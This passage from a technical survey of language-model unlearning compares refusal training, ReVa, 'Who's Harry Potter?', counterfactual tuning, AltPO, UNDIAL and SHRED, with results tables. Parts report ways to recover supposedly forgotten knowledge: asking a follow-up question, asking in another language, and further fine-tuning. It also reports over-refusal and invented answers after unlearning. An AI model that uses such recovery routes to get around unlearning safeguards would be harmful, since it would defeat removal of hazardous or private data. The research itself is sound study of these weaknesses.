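Refusal training did best on the format it was trained on. It had almost no effect on multiple choice, which is consistent with a loss that never teaches the model to avoid the letter of the correct option. In every format, refusal training affected the retain set nearly as much as the forget set, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to refuse a style of question.

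The comparison with gradient ascent is less controlled, because Ye and colleagues ran ascent on continuous text and refusal training on questions and answers. Some of ascent's better transfer may therefore come from the training data. Its advantage also depended on the model. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ascent lowered the probability of the correct multiple-choice answer by only 3%, compared with 11% for refusal training.

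Multiple-choice results need some care because they can depend on the scoring method. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes two methods, which compare either the probabilities of the answer letters or those of the full answer texts. After fine-tuning, unlearned models recovered their original accuracy under letter scoring but not under full-text scoring.

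Multiple-choice tests can also miss over-refusal, much as they missed RMU's damage to free answers. Ye and colleagues found that refusal training hardly changed scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which asks for free answers. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 model lost about one point on MMLU but refused almost every question about people it should still have known.

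The format problem also occurs across languages, and not only with refusals. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script and found that fewer than 20% of the alternative ways of eliciting a fact were blocked as fully as the one used for unlearning.

Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the person, since the person stays the same across formats. Their method, rank-one concept redirection, records the internal activation that a name such as "Stephen King" produces and edits one weight matrix so that this activation leads to the representation of another person, such as Donald Trump. The edit takes seconds. It lowered the probability of the right answer by 71%, 60%, 25% and 29% in the four formats, with a loss of at most 8% on the retain set. But the model may answer questions about King with facts about Trump, which loses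 the main advantage of a refusal.

### Refusals that do not survive a second question

A refusal is useful only if it reflects what the model can still do. Gu and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on WMDP's biology questions. They call unlearning honest if the model keeps its other abilities and consistently says that it doesn't know the forgotten material, so plausible invented answers count as dishonest.

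They compared nine methods. One was refusal training with answer preservation. Three disrupted the model's internal features or predictions: RMU, its variant BLUR, and maximum entropy. The other five were gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of gradient ascent and NPO designed to withstand small changes in the weights. For refusal training, they had another language model write about 10,000 questions from WMDP's biology papers and paired each with one of ten refusals.

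After each refusal, Gu and colleagues asked the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted a "yes" or another refusal as consistent. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. It includes refusal training and their own method, ReVa, which they applied after another unlearning method.

| Model | Refused once | Refused twice | Share of refusals that survived |
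|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Methods that disrupt internal features rarely led the model to refuse. Refusal training after RMU produced many refusals, but most disappeared after one follow-up.

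Part of that drop may come from a mismatch between the training and the test. The ten refusals included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which states a policy without claiming ignorance. A model that declined for that reason could answer "no" without contradicting itself when asked whether it was sure it didn't know. ReVa instead trains on examples that admit ignorance, which suit the follow-up question better.

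Refusal training without RMU gives clearer evidence of hidden knowledge. After refusal training with answer preservation, a second model, with eight billion weights, refused 15% of open questions, and only about a third of those refusals persisted after the follow-up. It still answered 70.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 71.1% before unlearning.

### Choosing "I don't know" for the wrong reason

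Gu and colleagues also added an option E to the multiple-choice questions. After unlearning with NPO, the eight-billion-parameter model chose E 71.0% of the time when E was "I don't know" and 71.1% of the time when E was "I like the weather in California". With SimNPO, the figure was 57.2% for both. These models were avoiding options A to D and had no particular preference for admitting ignorance.

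When Gu and colleagues moved the extra option to a random position, the rate at which the NPO model chose it fell to 19% for "I don't know" and 18% for the irrelevant sentence, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The rates for refusal training with answer preservation were only slightly higher, at 22% and 20%. The original model chose "I don't know" 10% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 4% of the time, a wider gap between the two than in any of the unlearned models. Training the model to say "I don't know" in free answers therefore hardly taught it to choose that answer from a list of options.

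### ReVa: a refusal in the hidden state

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, produces refusals without refusal labels. It has three steps:

1. Make the model forget with RMU or a similar method.
2. Ask the unlearned model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private person has, with instructions to admit ignorance. Average the hidden states just before it answers to get a refusal vector $r$.
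3. Train the hidden states on forget-set text to match a multiple of $r$, while keeping those on retain text unchanged.

The third step uses RMU's loss with the refusal vector in place of the random one. The first step, RMU itself, is essential. When Gu and colleagues skipped it and applied ReVa at layer 18, their best setting, the model refused only 2.4% of questions and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%. With RMU first, accuracy was 30.6%, not far above chance.

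ReVa also damaged the model less than refusal training did. After RMU, the model followed the answer format in 94.6% of cases with ReVa and 86.8% with refusal training. Its multiple-choice answers also varied far less with the wording of the prompt under ReVa than under refusal training. On retained questions, it endorsed its own earlier answers 91% of the time with ReVa and 83% with refusal training. However, the refusal rate with ReVa fell from 64% in the first round of questioning to 25% in the fifth.

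On two A6000 GPUs, RMU took 4 minutes, ReVa 6, SimNPO 25, and refusal training with answer preservation 211. If ReVa's time excludes the RMU run that must precede it, the total is about 10 minutes. The amount of training probably explains the gap as much as the kind of label does, since refusal training made five passes over thousands of generated questions and ReVa ran for at most 150 steps.

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) also separate forgetting from refusing, but they train both at once in models that process images and text. An NPO-style loss suppresses only the words that carry the private fact, such as a person's name. To train refusals, they instruct a frozen copy of the original model to treat the information as unavailable, then use this copy to score the text that the model in training produces. They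 remove the true answer's tokens from the copy's predictions so that the copy can't reintroduce the fact.

On a four-billion-weight model, this cut multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set from 49% to 2%, and free answers no longer overlapped with the true ones. But guessing would normally score far above 2%. Chen, Wen and colleagues warn that a model that consistently ranks the true answer last still holds recoverable knowledge, and a score this low may mean that the model has learned which answer to avoid. On an eight-billion-weight model, accuracy fell to 5% on the forget set but only from 61% to 40% on a separate test set, so the forgetting again did not fully carry over to other questions.

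## Replacing answers with plausible invented facts

A substitute label can also be a plausible false answer, so the model still answers questions about the forgotten subject but gets the facts wrong. "Who's Harry Potter?", an early method of this kind, derives its false answers from the model's own predictions about someone else. Later methods, known as counterfactual tuning, train on false answers or whole false biographies written by a language model.

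### How "Who's Harry Potter?" builds its labels

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They decided against a reversed loss for two reasons. Most tokens in a novel have little to do with its plot, so training on "Hello. My name is Harry" with that loss would mainly damage the model's ability to predict the phrase "my name is". And where "Ron" and "Hermione" were both likely predictions, lowering the probability of one would raise the probability of the other. Instead, they combined two methods to estimate what a model never trained on the books would have predicted at each token.

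The first uses an overtrained copy of the model, which they called the reinforced model. They trained it for three more passes on the books and on synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, 3.1 million tokens in all. This copy drifts towards Harry Potter even without a cue, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A token whose logit has risen in the copy is therefore probably specific to the books, and the method lowers it:

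$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{orig}} - \alpha\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{orig}}).$$

Task arithmetic uses the same kind of overtrained copy but subtracts weights instead of logits. The logit formula fails when the original model already gives a name such a high probability that more training hardly raises its logit. It can also fail when the original model gives "Ron" the highest probability but the copy gives it to "Hermione", because the formula then lowers only the logit for "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely.

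The second way uses a dictionary. GPT-4 listed expressions peculiar to the books from random passages and suggested a generic replacement for each, producing about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model then predicted each next token in a version of the books that contained the generic terms. The aim was to break the link between Harry and magic. If the model had only learned to write "Jon" for "Harry", anyone could recover the books' content by swapping the names back.

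The full procedure has five steps:

1. Overtrain a copy of the model on the books.
2. Replace the dictionary terms in each block of text $x$ to get a generic version $x'$, and record the original model's logits on $x'$.
3. Run the overtrained copy on the unaltered text $x$ and combine the two sets of logits, using $\alpha = 5$:

$$v_{\text{label}} = v_{\text{orig}}(x') - \alpha\max\big(0,\; v_{\text{reinf}}(x) - v_{\text{orig}}(x')\big).$$

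4. At each position, take the token with the highest value as the label.
5. Fine-tune the original model for about 150 steps, with the unaltered text as input and the new labels as targets.

In the sentence "Harry Potter studies", for example, the dictionary might replace the name with "Jon Miller". The logits in this table are made up for illustration.

| Next token | Original model, "Jon Miller studies" | Overtrained copy, "Harry Potter studies" | Increase | Combined value |
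|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −24.0 |
| at | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| **the** | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0 | **2.8** |
| law | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The dictionary alone would have selected "at", which might be followed by "Hogwarts". The overtrained copy gives "at" a slightly higher logit, which is enough to make "the" the label instead. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "the", as it might with anyone else's name.

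Eldan and Russinovich tracked the real probabilities for this prompt. The probability of "magic" fell from 22% to 18% after 40 steps, 8% after 80 and zero after 120. "The" rose from 9% to 57%, while "at" fell from 17% to 9%.

Every token gets its own label, so the method works on running text as well as on questions and answers. In one passage, the label for "Harry" was "Jack", and in a sentence about characters pointing their wands, the label for "wands" was "gaze". But the labels can contradict the text before them. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the second "Harry" would get the label "Jon", which teaches the model to change a character's name mid-sentence. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left each dictionary term out of the loss after its first appearance in a block, and lowered the logits of replacements that had already appeared.

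### What the model forgot, and what it kept

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. On 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On 30 of these prompts, adapted so that the next token would reveal any familiarity, the average probability of book-specific tokens fell from 0.244 to 0.006. Scores on general benchmarks dropped slightly, for instance from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described him as "a British actor, writer, and director". Nobody had written that claim into the training data; the model had learned to treat the name as unfamiliar and made up an answer.

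Most of the unlearning came from the dictionary. Without it, the overtrained copy had no effect on answers to simple prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but the HellaSwag score fell further, to 0.54.

After unlearning, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that these traces came from material outside the books, and released the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got it to identify Harry Potter as J. K. Rowling's character by asking in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than the original paper reported.

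The novels also suit the method because they are full of distinctive names and GPT-4 could draw on its existing knowledge of them when compiling the dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich were unsure whether the method would work on non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas.

### One name for several methods

Later benchmarks often include "WHP" as a baseline, but the label covers quite different procedures. For the MUSE benchmark, Lee and colleagues kept the overtrained copy and dropped both the dictionary and the fine-tuning. Their version mixes the two models' probabilities each time it generates a token:

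$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{orig}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinf}} - p_{\text{orig}}).$$

The result can be negative, so an implementation needs a way to remove negative values. For example, if the original model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the copy gives it 0.9, then $\alpha = 1$ yields −0.1. Since this version changes no weights, it belongs to neither family of approximate unlearning.

It also lacks the part that mattered most in the original tests, and its results on the Harry Potter books are consistent with that omission. The model's overlap with the books' exact wording fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. But its score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9. On news articles, the same procedure removed more than retraining did, but it also cut the retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to 28.3.

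Chen and colleagues classify WHP as data manipulation and combine it with a retain term, so their version presumably involves training. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, describe it as relabelling with generic substitutes. Qiu and colleagues place it among methods that match a reference distribution, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, place it among those that work on the weights. The original procedure is data manipulation because it ends with ordinary cross-entropy training on replaced labels, although it uses a second model's logits to choose those labels.

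### Twenty names instead of one

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the opposite simplification in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* and kept only the name change. They wanted a model to forget one person without forgetting everything else in the same document. For example, a model that forgets the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach should still know that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein, even if his Wikipedia page mentions it.

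For each of 20 little-known or made-up names $c_i$, they substitute $c_i$ for Wattenbach, instruct the original model to complete a passage about $c_i$, and record its whole next-token distribution. They then transfer any probability on the substitute name back to "Wattenbach", which stops the unlearned model from switching to another person in mid-passage. The training target is the average,

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_{\text{orig}}^{(i)}(y \mid x_i'),$$

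and the model learns to match it by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p_w)$ on the unaltered text. This has the same gradient as cross-entropy with $\hat p$ as the label, so the method is still relabelling, with a spread of possible tokens in place of a single one.

| | Original method | MUSE version | Liu and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement of names and terms | About 1,500 terms, one replacement each | No | 20 replacement names per person |
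| Label | One token | None | Average distribution |
| Changes the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

After unlearning, the model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information wasn't available. Liu and colleagues did not train for this behavior, and they trained the model only on Wikipedia pages, not on questions. Averaging led to it because twenty names produce many different guesses about a birth year, so no single guess stands out in the average, and "I don't know" can become the most likely reply. The training used no retain data, yet the model kept most of its other knowledge.

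Using just one replacement name produced more invented answers but brought the model closer to a retrained model on TOFU. The operator must therefore choose between fewer invented answers and a closer match to retrained models, which also produce confident guesses. The test on real people covered 100 individuals whose Wikipedia pages got fewer than 2,000 views a month, because Liu and colleagues considered it impractical to remove knowledge of celebrities without damaging the model.

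Changing the name might not protect a detail that can be guessed from it, such as an email address. Suppose Mira Holt's real address is mira.holt@example.org. If the model guesses paul.marston@example.org for the substitute Paul Marston, and the program also restores names inside addresses, the label for Mira Holt becomes her real address.

### Training on invented answers and passages

In counterfactual tuning, the operator has a language model write false answers to questions about the subject, or whole false passages, and then trains the target model on them with the ordinary loss, so no names need to be swapped.

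Much of the evidence on this approach comes from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around 200 of the world's most famous people. The operator gets only a name, with no forget set or retain set, so the model to be unlearned has to write its own training texts. The benchmark includes about 13,000 questions on the forgotten people, more than half of them adversarial. Some are in other languages, for instance, and some describe a person whose name the model must supply. A further 11,000 questions test neighbouring facts. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

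Jin and colleagues tested invented descriptions with direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer the false description to its own accurate one. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, this method and gradient ascent both lowered the score on the forget set from 79.6 to 41.9, but training on invented descriptions did more damage to other knowledge. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0 after gradient ascent and to 55.2 after training on invented descriptions. On TriviaQA, the general quiz, the score fell from 53.5 to 52.5 and 25.8, respectively.

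Jin and colleagues suggested that rewarding the model for making things up encourages it to do so elsewhere. But the quiz score of Phi-3 Mini, a second, smaller model, did not change, although it was only 15.1 to begin with.

### The retain cost of invented facts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, examined the problem more closely with RWKU+, an extension of the benchmark with the same 200 people. They define retain cost as the accuracy lost on the retain set for each unit lost on the forget set:

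$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}.$$

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B and a seven-billion-weight Mistral model. A cost of 0.5 means the model loses one point on other questions for every two points of forgetting. "Counterfactual tuning" here means ordinary training on false passages. The two methods below it also penalize the true answer. One of them, AltPO, uses several invented answers to each question.

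| Method | Llama: forget accuracy | Llama: retain accuracy | Llama: retain cost | Mistral: retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **Counterfactual tuning** | 0.624 | 0.532 | **1.30** | **1.60** |
| Preference for false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
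| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more of what it should have kept than of what it should have forgotten. Damage usually accelerates as a model forgets more, but that can't explain counterfactual tuning's high ratio, because it also caused the least forgetting. AltPO did much better. On Llama, it caused more forgetting than any other method, and its ratio was not far above the 0.54 for a version of preference optimization that uses refusals. Training on invented answers therefore need not damage what the model should keep as much as counterfactual tuning, the simplest method, suggests.

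### Inventions that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues attribute this serious drawback partly to contradictions in the training data. When a language model writes each false passage independently, one may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Passages can also contradict each other less directly. For example, changing his father in one and his grandfather in another can produce an impossible family tree.

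The effect on training is visible in a single prediction. As with any substitute label, training on a false city $s$ moves the logits by $e(s) - p$, where $p$ holds the model's current probabilities. For two different false cities, the dot product of the two updates is

$$\big(e(s_1)-p\big)\cdot\big(e(s_2)-p\big) = \sum_v p_v^2 - p_{s_1} - p_{s_2}.$$

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.90 on the true answer, Portland, and almost nothing on Beijing or Tokyo. The updates toward the two false cities have a dot product of about 0.81 and a cosine of 0.45. They mostly align because both lower Portland's probability. Once Portland has fallen to 0.10 and the false cities have reached 0.45 each, the dot product is −0.49 and the cosine is −0.94, so the updates nearly cancel. Further training pulls the shared weights back and forth without removing much more of the truth, which could easily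 damage other knowledge.

Ye and colleagues measured these cosines for whole passages after 100 warm-up steps. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had opposing gradients, compared with nearly half the pairs of invented passages.

To remove the contradictions, they had a language model extract a profile of each person, including birth date, birthplace, education and family. The model then changed the values together, so that a birthplace of Beijing came with China as the country. It wrote 500 passages from this false profile, and a program searched each passage for the agreed facts and sent back any that lacked them for rewriting. Opposing gradients almost disappeared, and the average cosine rose to 0.69. Some of that rise may reflect 500 passages repeating the same few facts.

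Ye and colleagues then trained Llama on mixtures of consistent and unconstrained passages. The table's last column is calculated from their accuracies, assuming the original model scored the same as in the main comparison.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | TriviaQA | Implied retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
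| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

With fully consistent passages, forget accuracy fell from 0.488 to 0.376 while retain accuracy hardly changed. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the result, since forgetting improved only when all of them were gone. But the retain accuracy results suggest a more gradual benefit. When 90% of the passages were consistent, the model forgot no more than before, but its retain accuracy had risen close to the level reached with fully consistent passages.

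Contradictions also explain only part of the problem. Damage of 0.65 is about twice that of gradient ascent or NPO. The unconstrained passages caused damage of 0.80 in this experiment but 1.30 in the main comparison, so the training settings or the particular passages seem to matter more than consistency.

Consistent data takes work to prepare. Training took about 10 minutes per person, hardly more than the 8 for gradient ascent, but 500 checked passages per person would mean 100,000 passages for all 200 people. Gradient ascent needs no invented text, and refusal training can reuse a stock sentence. The checks also require facts that fit into a profile. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text, with causes and chains of related events, would be much harder to keep consistent.

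### Falsehoods on unrelated questions

Ye and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call hallucination spillover, in which training a model on falsehoods about some people makes it produce more falsehoods about everything else. They measured it with HaluEval, a set of general questions and answers for testing hallucination. The table shows the share of cases without hallucination, so higher is better.

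| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| Preference for refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| Preference for false passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |

The paper also divides the drop in this score by the accuracy lost on the forget set and calls the result hallucination cost. On Llama, it was 0.11 for gradient ascent and 0.08 for NPO. The paper reports 1.235 for counterfactual tuning, but its own accuracies give 1.09.

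The refusal methods' high scores on Llama are misleading. A model that declines to answer can't state a falsehood, so over-refusal looks like honesty on this test. On Mistral, both methods scored below the original model.

The three methods that train on invented facts had the lowest scores on both models, but some of this could be due to lost knowledge. Ye and colleagues formally define spillover as a rise in the chance of a wrong answer on unrelated questions, and that chance would also rise if the model had only forgotten things. On Llama, the three methods also had the lowest retain accuracy.

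Mistral allows a fairer comparison because gradient ascent and counterfactual tuning left it with nearly the same retain accuracy, 0.584 and 0.590. Its HaluEval scores were 0.772 and 0.706, respectively. That gap of about seven points is a better estimate of the harm from the invented facts themselves than the full 11-point drop from the original model, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

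It is unclear whether consistent data would solve this problem too, because Ye and colleagues did not repeat HaluEval with the consistent profiles and their other tests gave mixed results. TriviaQA fell from 0.475 to 0.441 when all the passages were consistent, the lowest score of any mixture. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, stayed at about 0.51. If contradictions in the data cause some of the wrong answers, consistent data should prevent those. But it still trains the model to assert falsehoods, and with more confidence, so some spillover would probably remain.

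Liu and colleagues' averaged labels may avoid both problems. Every passage draws on the same 20 names, so the labels are less likely to conflict, and they spread the probability over many guesses instead of concentrating it on one. Their model mostly responded that it did not know. However, they measured invented answers only on questions about the people the model was meant to forget, so it is unclear whether the model would also be more truthful about everything else.

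## Methods that change both the labels and the loss

Several methods change both the labels and the loss, unlike counterfactual tuning, which trains on replacement answers with the ordinary loss, and gradient ascent, which reverses the loss on the original answers. AltPO, for instance, trains on invented answers and also penalizes the true one. These methods are hard to place in either family, partly because changing a label also changes the loss.

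### A label is a target distribution

Suppose training pulls the model's prediction $p$ for one token towards a target distribution $y$. The cross-entropy loss, and the change in the logits after a step of size $\eta$, are

$$L = -\sum_v y_v \log p_v, \qquad \Delta z = \eta\,(y - p).$$

Ordinary training on the true token $t$ is the case $y = e(t)$, and relabelling with a substitute $s$ is the case $y = e(s)$. Gradient ascent also fits this form. Its update, $\eta\,(p - e(t))$, is the one that results from the target

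$$y = 2p - e(t),$$

held fixed for that step. The table shows the targets for the earlier prediction about Mira Holt's office. It includes UNDIAL and SHRED, two methods explained below that lower or delete the true token in the model's own prediction.

| Method | Houston (true) | Texas | Dallas | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Relabelling with "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
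| Random wrong labels, on average | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SHRED | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| UNDIAL, strength 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent, first step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent, after five steps | −0.96 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent's target changes whenever the prediction changes, while the other targets in the table are fixed. Once the true token's probability drops below one half, the target for that token becomes negative. No predicted probability can match a negative target, so training never converges.

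The families therefore differ in how much of the target output they specify. A substitute label sets a target probability for every token. UNDIAL changes one token's score and keeps the original model's scores for the rest. Gradient ascent pushes one token's probability down without setting a target value.

This equivalence is exact for a single prediction but not for a whole answer, because replacing an answer also changes the model's input for each later token. "Who's Harry Potter?" keeps the original text as input, so in this respect it is closer to UNDIAL than to refusal training. RMU and task arithmetic don't fit the scheme because they don't define a target for the output.

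### Preferring one answer to another

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the true answer and a substitute together. Let $r$ be the true answer's probability relative to the original model, as in NPO, and let $r'$ be the same ratio for the substitute $a'$. The loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{r}{r'}\right)^{\beta}\right), \qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}} = W\,\big(\nabla\log p_w(a\mid q)-\nabla\log p_w(a'\mid q)\big),$$

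$$\text{with}\quad W = \frac{2(r/r')^{\beta}}{1+(r/r')^{\beta}}.$$

Each step makes the true answer less likely and the substitute more likely, and the steps get smaller as the gap between the two grows. Without $r'$, this is the NPO loss.

When the substitute is a refusal, $W$ can weaken the pressure on the true answer too early. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of one in a billion and rises to 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ falls to 0.27 even if the true answer is as likely as before. If an invented answer instead rises from 1% to 10%, $W$ falls only to 0.89, so most of the pressure on the true answer remains.

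Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, proposed unlearning with invented answers. Their method, AltPO, prompts the original model to rewrite each true answer with different facts, samples five rewrites and applies the DPO loss to each, along with an ordinary loss on retain data. They argue that learning a stock refusal requires larger changes to the weights because it is so unlike the model's usual answers.

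The update rule suggests another advantage of invented answers over refusals. If the true answer is "Mira Holt's office is in Houston" and the invented one is "Mira Holt's office is in Denver", the two updates cancel exactly on the words before the city, so only the fact changes. "I do not know" differs from the true answer at the first word, so nothing cancels, and the loss lowers the probability of ordinary sentence openings along with that of the fact.

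Mekala and colleagues also varied the answers and the loss separately, which few other studies do. The table shows their results for forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors with a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The last column is the share of forget-set questions for which GPT-4o mini judged the model's answer sensible and consistent with the question, whether or not it was true.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible answers |
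|---|---|---|---|
| True answer penalized (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Refusal preferred to true answer (DPO) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Invented answers, ordinary loss | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Invented answers, ordinary loss, plus ascent on true answer | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Invented answers, DPO-style loss without the true answer | $3\times10^{-12}$ | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| **Invented answers preferred to true answer (AltPO)** | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

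Invented answers kept the output sensible, but forget quality exceeded 0.05 only when the loss also penalized the true answer. Forget quality is somewhat biased toward such a penalty because it compares the probabilities of true and wrong answers. When plain gradient ascent replaced the DPO loss as the penalty, the same invented answers gave much lower forget quality and barely half as many sensible answers. NPO's 0.52 in the last column is uncertain because the paper's main results give 0.20 for the same setting.

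The number of invented answers per question had a large effect on forget quality, which was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues wanted several answers so that the model wouldn't confidently repeat a single falsehood. The average probability the model assigned to its own answers fell from 0.87 with one invented answer to 0.65 with ten. This caution is probably welcome, but it departs from the usual standard of matching the retrained model, whose average was 0.89.

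AltPO has performed better on TOFU than on real celebrities, where Ye and colleagues found that it caused nearly twice as much loss of retained knowledge per unit of forgetting as NPO.

### Lowering the true token in the model's own predictions

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, replace each label with an edited copy of the original model's prediction. They subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the true token's logit and convert the result back to probabilities:

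$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{orig}} - \gamma\,e(t)\big).$$

The model then trains towards $y$ with cross-entropy. The loss differs from ordinary training only in that the target is spread over many tokens.

Subtracting $\gamma$ divides the true token's odds by $e^{\gamma}$ and leaves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. If the original model assigned a well-memorized token a probability of 0.99, $\gamma = 3$ lowers its target only to 0.83, while $\gamma = 10$ lowers it to below 0.01.

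At the start of training, the update is gradient ascent multiplied by a constant:

$$y - p = \frac{p_t - y_t}{1-p_t}\,\big(p - e(t)\big).$$

For "Houston" at a probability of 0.70 and a strength of 3, UNDIAL's first step is in the same direction as ascent's and twice as large. For a token at 0.99 and a strength of 10, it is almost a hundred times as large, which makes up for ascent's slow start on memorized text. Unlike ascent, UNDIAL has a point at which it stops.

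Dong and colleagues tested this on passages that a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights had memorized. They measured the quality of the model's ordinary writing with MAUVE, a score of how closely generated text resembles human text. The model scored 0.72 before unlearning. When UNDIAL and NPO had each roughly halved the extraction likelihood, from 0.20 to 0.11, their MAUVE scores were nearly equal at 0.67 and 0.69. When the extraction likelihood was reduced further, to 0.02 for UNDIAL and 0.04 for NPO, the scores were 0.45 and 0.03. UNDIAL's text also got worse, and its perplexity rose from 17 to 66. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 changed little, as expected when the true token's target is already close to zero.

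UNDIAL didn't use a retain set in these tests. On MUSE's news articles, it also kept its utility score above 0.4 through a series of unlearning requests, while the other methods' scores fell close to zero.

SHRED, the May 2026 method of Hu and colleagues, selects the half of the tokens in each forget-set text that the original model found least likely. It assumes that names, dates and other specific details are harder to predict than grammar. It deletes the true token from the target at the selected positions and uses the original model's prediction as the target at the rest, which serves the purpose of a retain term. A second version also deletes the most likely alternatives, up to 90% of the probability, to remove paraphrases.

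Selecting two tokens from Mira Holt's five-token address would pick the ones with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. This blocks the exact address, but someone who supplied those two tokens could probably still get the rest. Weighted gradient ascent does the opposite, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently.

The printed loss appears to contain an error. It compares the two models only over the tokens that remain after the deletion. The models start out identical on those tokens, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. The actual code presumably includes the deleted token in the comparison.

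Hu and colleagues treat editing every position as essentially the same as UNDIAL, and found that editing 50% to 75% of positions gave a better balance of forgetting and utility. SHRED also resisted recovery of the forgotten answers. After further training on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget-set questions, the average probability of the true answers rose by 0.15, compared with 0.47 for NPO, 0.67 for RMU and 0.05 for a retrained model. SHRED did more damage to retained knowledge on MUSE's news articles, where the score fell from 0.55 to 0.39.

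In one of the paper's examples of success, SHRED only partly succeeds. The invented author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. The retrained model outputs August 12, 1971, while the SHRED model outputs March 25, 1951, which still has the right year. SHRED may have left the year's tokens alone.

### Mixing ascent with ordinary training

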